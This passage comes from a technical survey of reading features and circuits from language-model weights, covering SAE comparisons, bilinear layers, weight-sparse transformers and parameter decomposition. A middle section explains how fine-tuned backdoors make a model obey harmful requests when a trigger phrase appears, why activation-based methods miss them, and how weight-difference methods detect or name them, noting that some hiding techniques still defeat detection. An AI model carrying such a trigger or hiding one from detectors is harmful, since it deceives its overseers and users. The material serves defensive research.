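| SAE, published descriptions | 45% / 44% | 41% / 41% | 33% / 42% | 35% / 49% |
| Chance | 25% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 17% / 20% | 24% / 20% |

ROTATE did best in every column, but around half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison also favours ROTATE, because the SAEs were trained to represent the residual stream rather than the weights of single neurons. The results show that ROTATE is better at describing a neuron, but not that its channels are better features of the model than SAE latents.

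Simpler ways of using the same weights did much worse. Avrahamy and colleagues treated a neuron's top 50 tokens as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 neurons from Gemma, this method scored 10% for faithfulness and 4% for completeness. The search for high kurtosis therefore improves greatly on plain vocabulary projection.

They also removed single channels from the weight vector that helps determine when a neuron is active. This pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on the texts closest to that channel and hardly changed it on other texts. Part of this effect follows from the set-up. They assigned each text to the channel that lined up best with its activations, so removing that channel was bound to weaken the neuron's response.

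The test on the output side avoids this problem. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a neuron's output column into the model in place of a token and prompted the model to repeat the "token". When they first removed a channel from the column, that channel's top tokens appeared 87–90% less often in the answers. Removing a different channel made those tokens slightly more common on average, though the results varied widely between neurons.

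For one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma, the channels reveal what the neuron does at both signs of its activation, while a single list of top tokens would have shown only one. Its activation is positive on code and formal text about positive and negative quantities, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its input vectors have channels for "negative" and for "until", which together explain the sign of the activation. The neuron promotes words like "positive" and "negative" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when it is negative.

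Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, and compared these with other automatic descriptions for 150 neurons in Llama. A language model judged which description better explained a given text. On texts that activated the neuron fairly strongly (ranked 100th to 500th), ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons against the strongest activation-based method. On the most strongly activating texts, a method that combined activating texts with plain vocabulary projection was nearly level with ROTATE. This makes sense because that method writes its descriptions from those texts, while the weights apply equally to the rest.

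The evaluation used people only to check the language models that served as judges. Three graduate students judged 50 items for each of two tasks, and the models agreed with the group's judgements at least as well as the students did. The students' judgements were not a human rating of ROTATE itself.

### Describing latents that a dictionary has already found

ROTATE looks for new units inside neurons. Weights can also help explain the latents of a dictionary already trained on activations. They can show how the rest of the model connects to each latent, but they can't repair a bad dictionary.

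Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this for transcoders with a method called WeightLens, which works through the layers from first to last. For each latent, it compares the direction the latent reads with the vectors of all input tokens and keeps the tokens whose match is at least four standard deviations from the mean. It then finds latents in earlier layers that write unusually strongly in that direction and adds the tokens in their descriptions to the candidates. If one of these earlier latents responds to "apologize", that token becomes a candidate for the later latent. Finally, WeightLens runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards any that don't activate the latent.

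So WeightLens does run the model, although it needs neither a large collection of text nor a language model to write explanations. The check matters because superposition can give two latents closely matching directions, and so a strong connection in the weights, even if they are never relevant to the same text. Anthropic found this interference to be a major obstacle to interpreting the weights of cross-layer transcoders, and dealt with it by averaging the connections over a dataset.

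WeightLens produced a checked description for 58.8% of transcoder latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, where many latents depend on context and don't respond to any single token on its own.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the WeightLens descriptions with two activation-based sets on about 250 latents per layer in Gemma. A language model used each description to write new examples and to sort existing text. The WeightLens descriptions were generally better for writing examples that activated the latent. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the latent stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the description. A list of tokens can be correct but incomplete, because the latent may also respond to something that depends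 on context.

When Golimblevskaia and colleagues changed a latent's activation, the output rarely moved strongly in the direction the latent's description implied, whichever method had produced the description. They suggest that changing one latent has little effect because other latents do much the same job. The latents that WeightLens couldn't describe also had worse activation-based descriptions, so WeightLens mainly covers the easier cases.

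For latents that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues go back to running the model on text, using a companion method called CircuitLens. It traces which earlier tokens contribute to a latent's activation through the attention heads. One latent in the middle of Gemma seemed to respond to assorted nouns. The contributing tokens included "the", "this", "former" and earlier mentions of the same thing, which showed that the latent responds when a text refers to something definite or already mentioned. The weights are the same for every text, but the researchers found this pattern only after seeing which tokens contributed through the heads.

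### Tokens and attention in SAE latents

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) analyze SAEs in a similar way. They project a latent's decoder direction onto the output vocabulary. They also project its encoder direction onto the input vocabulary to see which tokens would activate it. They call a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike and have vectors that point in similar directions, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

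None of these measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the measure's median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and apply the same cutoffs to every layer. The table shows how much this choice affects the share of latents that pass on the output side, averaged over all layers.

| Cutoffs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (25th percentile) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
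| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Strict (75th percentile) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Saying that weights explain a quarter of SAE latents would therefore be misleading. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changes little with the cutoffs. In Gemma, the share explained is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, almost no early latents promote a clear set of tokens, but over half do in the last layer. Many early latents instead recognise particular tokens in the input, but almost none do after the first third of the model.

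The difference comes from the vocabulary matrices. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so a direction that matches an input token also matches that token at the output. Llama has two separate matrices, so a researcher who projected only onto the output vocabulary would wrongly conclude that its early latents have no clear meaning.

A language model's classifications, based only on the top five tokens, mostly matched Liu and Deng's. But the comparison included only latents that had passed or failed all three tests, which left out the borderline cases.

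Their ablation test is stronger evidence. In each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama, they took up to 100 semantic latents and removed each one on the text that activated it most. They compared each with a latent that had failed all three tests, had a decoder vector of similar length and was active at the same position. Removing the semantic latent changed the score of its own top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the comparison latent changed that token's score by about 0.1 or less.

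This comparison is somewhat one-sided, since there was no reason to expect the partner to affect that particular token. But the semantic latents also had a much larger effect on the model's predictions overall, with a median KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for the partners. The projection therefore identifies latents that have a real effect on the output, along with a token they influence.

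A latent can also matter without promoting any token by affecting where the next layer's attention heads read from. Liu and Deng multiply each decoder direction by a head's query and key matrices to score how strongly one latent would attend to another. Some latents would direct nearly all their attention in a particular head to ten others. Removing such a latent on real text changed that head's attention pattern a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a similar latent without this property.

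In Gemma, the latents without a clear token meaning tended to have stronger attention scores, so a description based only on tokens would miss what they do. These scores are approximate because they are computed separately for each latent and leave out how the model rescales the combined stream before attention.

### What fine-tuning changed

WeightLens and Liu and Deng's method both start from dictionaries trained on activations, so neither can find a feature that the dictionary lacks. Fine-tuned models offer a way around this. If a researcher has the model from before fine-tuning, subtracting its weights from the new ones leaves only what fine-tuning changed:

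$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{after}} - W_{\mathrm{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

When the original weight matrix is subtracted from the fine-tuned one, the singular vectors with the largest singular values show the largest changes. For an input **a**, the fine-tuned matrix's output has an extra σᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **a**) along each direction **u**ᵢ.

Reading features from the weights is especially useful for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Suppose fine-tuning adds 5**uv**ᵀ to one matrix. On ordinary text, **v** · **a** is zero, so the matrix's output is unchanged. When the trigger appears, **v** · **a** is 1 and the matrix adds 5**u** to its output, which makes the model obey a harmful request.

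If a researcher's text doesn't contain the trigger, the activations show no trace of this change. An SAE trained on them can't learn **u**, however large its dictionary, because **u** never appears in the data. A singular value decomposition of ΔW returns both **u** and **v**. This is the clearest case of structure that sampled activations miss. In the colours and shapes example, by contrast, the activations contained the relevant information, but the SAE divided it up unhelpfully.

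In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show that activation-based methods struggle even when the trigger is merely rare. They studied a model that refuses a harmful request unless it contains a trigger. PCA on the activations separated prompts with and without the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. One singular vector of the weight change separated the two groups cleanly.

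Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 singular vectors from the weight change in each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix. As the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely the activations line up with these vectors and flags any text that falls outside the range seen so far. They tested it on nine types of backdoored model. In eight, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary text, and they got much better results with other words.

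The vectors come from the weights alone, but WeightWatch can't flag a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Interpreting the vectors also required running the models on text. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model summarise the conversations at either extreme of each vector. They found 26 vectors related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in response to half of 50 test prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others.

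### Naming the backdoor without triggering it

Petrowitsch and colleagues went further by turning the singular vectors into lists of tokens. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that mentions whales whenever its input contains a certain code. For each method, they merged the token lists from different layers into one ranking of about 72,600 words and looked for a word that named the hidden behaviour.

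With plain vocabulary projection of the weight change, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th. With a refined Jacobian lens, which allows for the effect of the later layers, a whale-related word came first. Fitting this lens requires running only the original model, on ordinary text and some labelled examples, none of which contain the trigger. In 11 of the 12 main tests, this version ranked a relevant word in the top ten.

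Comparing the outputs of the two models on ordinary text also put a whale word first. This worked because the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of whale words even without the trigger. In a version of the backdoor without that increase, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place in the comparison of outputs but stayed first in the weight-based ranking. Other ways of hiding a backdoor defeat the weight-based methods, and no method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested works against all of them.

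The rankings also don't test full detection, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, while a real investigator would have to pick them out of a list. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The whale words didn't rank highly in these controls, but for a backdoor that turned off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked highly in the control too. In that case, the weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

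Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on it. These scores aren't very informative alone, because two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens very similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore looks for tokens whose scores stand out from their scores in a few harmless fine-tunes. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

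Like the weight-based rankings of whale words, this method never runs the suspect model. Changes in the weights it examines reveal the trigger, but not the mechanism behind the behaviour. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the other weights are enough to carry out the behaviour.

All three methods require the original model. It is often available, since many open-weight models are derived from a public one, but subtracting its weights can't reveal anything it had already learned. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the originals. This detected the backdoor perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

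## Can a model be built so that its weights are easier to read?

The weights of an ordinary language model are hard to read because nonlinear functions make a weight's effect depend on the input, and superposition involves each weight in several computations. Some researchers therefore train models designed to reduce these problems. Bilinear layers omit the usual nonlinear function, and weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that superposition is difficult.

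### Why a ReLU gets in the way

For any single input, a ReLU layer is just a linear map. If we leave out the constants, its output is

$$W_2\,D(\mathbf{x})\,W_1\,\mathbf{x}$$

where D(**x**) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The matrices W₁ and W₂ are fixed, but D changes with the input, and n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off.

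Ignoring D can give a badly wrong answer. In the absolute-value network, the output rises with x when x is positive and falls as x rises when x is negative. But multiplying the weights straight through gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which would mean that the input has no effect. You need to know the sign of the input to tell which weights affect the output.

### Multiplying instead of switching

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer that avoids this problem. Called a bilinear layer, it is a gated MLP with input matrices W and V but without the nonlinear function:

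$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = P\,\big[(W\mathbf{x}) \odot (V\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and P is the output matrix. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output. But no neuron switches on or off, so the same formula applies to every input.

Suppose you want to know what makes the layer write along a direction **u**. Let **w**ₐ and **v**ₐ be neuron a's rows in W and V, and let cₐ be how strongly the neuron writes along **u**. The amount written is then

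$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_a c_a(\mathbf{w}_a\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{v}_a\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}^{\top}M\mathbf{x}, \qquad M = \sum_a c_a\,\mathbf{w}_a\mathbf{v}_a^{\top}$$

This is a quadratic form, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ multiplies the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ matters, and you can share it equally between the two. That gives a symmetric matrix, which always has real eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors **q**ᵢ at right angles to each other:

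$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{q}_i\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in the layer's input, and its eigenvalue shows how strongly that direction pushes the output towards **u**, or away from it if the eigenvalue is negative. Pearce and colleagues use the eigenvectors as features. Once someone has chosen **u**, these are features of the model, because calculating them takes only its weights.

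A single neuron is enough to show the steps. Let its two input vectors be **w** = (1, 1) and **v** = (1, −1), and its output weight 1. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the output is x₁² − x₂², which matches the result of multiplying out (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). The eigenvectors show that x₁ raises the output and x₂ lowers it, independently of each other. From the raw weights alone, you could mistake the sum and the difference of the inputs for the neuron's features.

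Doubling **w** and halving **v** leaves Q unchanged, so the method also removes some of the ambiguity that makes ordinary weights hard to compare. But because the input's component along each eigenvector is squared, an input and its negative have the same effect unless the layer also has constants.

### Strokes and edges in image models

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The last matrix has one row for each digit, and that row serves as the direction **u**. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. In a similar network for pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

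Only a small share of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large enough to matter, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When Pearce and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8–0.9 with the earlier ones. SAEs trained on the same model often differ more than this, though a one-layer digit classifier is a far easier case than a language model.

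In one test with a known answer, the network had to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark reversed. A single eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. Earlier researchers had worked out how an ordinary network did this task, but they needed the original data and a hint. However, the task suits bilinear layers unusually well, because squaring treats a picture and its negative alike.

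The eigenvectors also revealed that networks trained without added noise responded to pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used this fault to construct patterns that made a network misclassify digits, and they did so without running the network or training anything. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to, including on images unlike its training data.

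### Language models still need a dictionary

In a deep language model, a middle layer writes directions for later layers to use, but we don't know in advance which directions those are. Pearce and colleagues took directions from SAEs trained on the layer's output. Their method therefore uses weights to explain how the layer computes a latent, but still relies on activations to choose the latent. If the SAE has a single latent for red squares but later layers read "red" and "square" separately, the eigenvectors will accurately explain a direction that the model doesn't use.

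The paper's main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output latent activates on words like "not" and promotes positive words like "good". The weights show that it depends on two kinds of input latent being active together, one for negations and one that promotes negative words like "bad". The layer thus reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word. The matrix Q for this latent has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66.

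You would expect such a pair from any layer that multiplies two features:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

If x₁ stands for negation and x₂ for negative sentiment, the two terms cancel when only one feature is present and give 1 when both are. The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two features rather than along either feature alone. Pearce and colleagues could interpret them because they also had SAE latents for the layer's input. They say they picked this example for its clarity.

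The broader results come from three models of up to 335 million parameters. For most output latents, two eigenvectors predicted the latent's strength with a correlation above 0.75. That correlation includes only tokens on which the latent was active, and the predictions are generally worse on other tokens.

These correlations depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. In one model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while normalised reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Apparently the latents kept moving towards directions that the layer computes in a simple way, long after the error had levelled off. Researchers could therefore use weights to help judge a dictionary, even if they can't yet use them to replace it.

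Applying singular value decomposition to the layer's weights for all outputs at once can find output directions without an SAE. In the digit classifier, the strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. Weaker directions were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this only on digits. Singular vectors must also be at right angles to each other, which is as much of a drawback here as in ordinary models.

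### What a bilinear layer costs

Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models for the same number of passes through the data and got a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReLU-gated layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. The SwiGLU model needed about 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared, because bilinear layers run faster.

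*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports a similar result for models with 500 million parameters. These models also use an attention calculation that is easier to analyse than the usual one, and they needed about 4% more data. Because the comparison has weaknesses, the post estimates that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better.

Researchers can also convert an existing model. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes a straight line as β shrinks to zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced β in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long with β unchanged. But the conversion alters the weights, so the eigenvectors describe the new model and are only indirect evidence of how the old one worked.

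Bilinear layers don't make a whole transformer readable. Stacking two of them gives products of four inputs, and attention normally keeps its own nonlinearity. Bilinear layers also don't discourage superposition.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, take the opposite approach, keeping a standard nonlinear function but using very few connections. While training these models, developed at OpenAI, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each step. The share of weights they keep shrinks over roughly the first half of training, from 100% to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also keep only a quarter of the activations in most parts of the network.

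Limiting a model to few nonzero weights works against superposition because a neuron needs a separate weight for each dimension of the residual stream that it reads. A feature spread over 2,000 dimensions would take 2,000 weights to read, while a feature stored in a single dimension takes only one. Training therefore favours storing features in single dimensions, so individual neurons and dimensions become reasonable candidates for features.

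Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing a string in Python has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Python strings can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four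 main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so even here the components have other uses.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average makes the model close two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

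Sparse models have a far greater disadvantage than bilinear layers, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of equal ability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits easier to read, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a drawback, but that the group accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

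### Does the model use the circuit?

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori made up a task in which the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough to get over 95% of these nonsense answers right, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

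In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". All the examples used to find circuits paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Many circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

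Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's searches also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and this may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures and thought they occurred because the search is free to choose which nodes to remove, so it can pick nodes whose removals happen to cancel out. The commenter suggested removing random or deliberately damaging combinations, as Braun and colleagues do in their strict check for parts of the weights.

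The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake that the complete model then made. They also showed that removing only the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, though they accept that their tests don't fully establish faithfulness.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all kinds of text. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was code that could be checked against any text.

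To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

Here L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it under the rule leaves the loss 0.00005 above normal, the recovery is 87.5%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the increase in loss, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and if it applied to no more than half of all tokens. For example, one weight in the Python model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

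According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description that identifies their use. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed in Gao and colleagues' Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and a small Pythia model.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
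|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports figures of 17–35% against 5–9% for new text. The strict test, which requires a weight's average score to be reliably high over ten samples, widens the gap. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

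Sometimes each of a neuron's input weights handles a different part of the neuron's job. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Some weights need more complex rules than others. For a weight involved in closing strings, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. More flexible rules might therefore raise the pass rates further.

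However, a rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. You can know that a weight matters at "import" without knowing how it changes the prediction there.

### Testing dictionaries against known features

A readable model can also be used to test SAEs, because researchers know what the SAEs should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a readable model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can write to the residual stream at each token. Automatic descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

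The output of such a layer is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, the neurons' output columns. An SAE should do well here, especially since the researchers gave it the right dictionary size and number of active latents. But the SAE latent closest to each true direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder. The transcoder had the advantage of being built like the layer, but it still did better when the researchers changed how it selected latents. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning from a layer's computation, and not just its output, helps to find the model's own features.

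### What this means for existing models

None of these results makes an ordinary model's weights readable as they stand. The low pass rates for dense models show that a single entry in a weight matrix is usually too small a unit to describe. Removing one entry often has very little effect, because the model spreads each computation over many weights. A dense model could still have readable parts made of many entries, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to such parts if someone finds them.

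Korznikov and colleagues illustrated how the mixing could arise by training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron mostly combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones, and its weights resembled a weighted average of theirs. This doesn't show that every dense model is a compressed version of some readable sparse model, because this dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one.

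Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results show that a sparse feature can correspond to a usable direction in a dense model, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit.

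Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few dimensions and writes to a few others. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained from scratch with equally few weights. Because this training optimized the factors to predict text, not to imitate GPT-2, the low loss doesn't show that they compute their predictions as GPT-2 does.

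## How does parameter decomposition split the weights into parts?

A trained model may have parts we can interpret, each made of many weights, even if a single weight is too small a unit to describe. Parameter decomposition looks for these parts by writing the weights as a sum and learning from data which parts are needed for each input.

Overlapping teams, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, have published three versions of parameter decomposition: attribution-based (APD) in January 2025, stochastic (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial (VPD) in 2026. The versions have nearly the same aims but use different methods to determine which parts are needed for a given input.

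### What the parts have to do

Suppose you write out all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ. Parameter decomposition looks for parts P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Several parts can contribute to the same weight, so a part isn't a subset of the weights. A weight of 0.7 could be the sum of 0.5 from one part, 0.3 from another and −0.1 from a third.

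Countless sets of parts add up to θ, so the method has three further aims. The network should need only a few parts on any one input. Removing the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each part should also be simple. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a model whose weights store the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. On a prompt that involves neither fact, removing both from the weights should do no harm.

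Each part must be simple. Otherwise, the whole network could count as one part, since it would add up to the original and no input would need more than one part. The usual measure of simplicity is a matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can write. A matrix of rank one has the form **uv**ᵀ, so it reads a single direction **v** and writes a single direction **u**.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call parts that meet these aims the network's mechanisms. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, which makes the feature a feature of the model. By this definition, a network has a "cat or car" feature only if some of its weights are dedicated to that combination.

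### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model in which Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions shows what kind of answer the method should give. Its input **x** has one number for each feature. A matrix W compresses the five numbers to two, and the same matrix turned on its side recovers them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

If the columns of W form a regular pentagon and have length 1, then

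$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank two, so a singular value decomposition gives two parts. Because the two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions work. The simplest choice puts the first row in one part and the second row in the other.

Researchers want to split W into five parts, each keeping one column of W and setting the others to zero. Each part has rank one because it maps one feature to one direction, and the five parts add up to W. The table shows what each part contributes to the compressed vector when only feature 2 is present, at strength 1.

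| Part of W | Contribution | Can you remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (0.31, 0) | No |
| Second row | (0, 0.95) | No |
| Column 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | No |
| Columns 1, 3, 4 and 5 | (0, 0) each | Yes, in any combination |

Suppose every entry of **b** is −0.31, just enough to cancel the interference between neighbouring features. The full network then returns 0.69 for feature 2 and zero for the rest. Removing the first row from the compression step lowers the output for feature 2 to about 0.6 and produces a false output of 0.25 for feature 3. Removing the other four columns changes nothing, because they multiply inputs that are zero.

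Singular value decomposition can't find the five columns because it never returns more parts than the rank of the matrix. Braun and colleagues point out that non-negative matrix factorisation has the same limit. Parameter decomposition allows more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, which is necessary if the network stores features in superposition. The five parts write along the network's five feature directions, so in this case splitting the weights also finds the features.

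Whether it is better to split the matrix into columns or rows depends on the data as well as on the matrix. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, an input needs 0.5 column parts on average and about 0.75 row parts. If all five features are always present, an input needs five column parts but only two row parts.

Sharkey, who worked on all three methods, discussed this dependence with Filan in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast. Filan gave the example of a car whose speedometer and steering wheel are both in use on every journey, so a decomposition based on ordinary driving might treat them as one part. Sharkey agreed that the method can tell mechanisms apart only if it has inputs on which they behave differently.

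### Why the rest must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test of a decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026), the VPD paper, gives a counterexample. Each training text gets its own part, a small set of weights made up to produce the right output for that text and marked as needed only there. One more part, marked as never needed, equals the original weights minus the sum of all the others. The parts add up to the original weights, and each text needs exactly one part, which produces the right output on its own.

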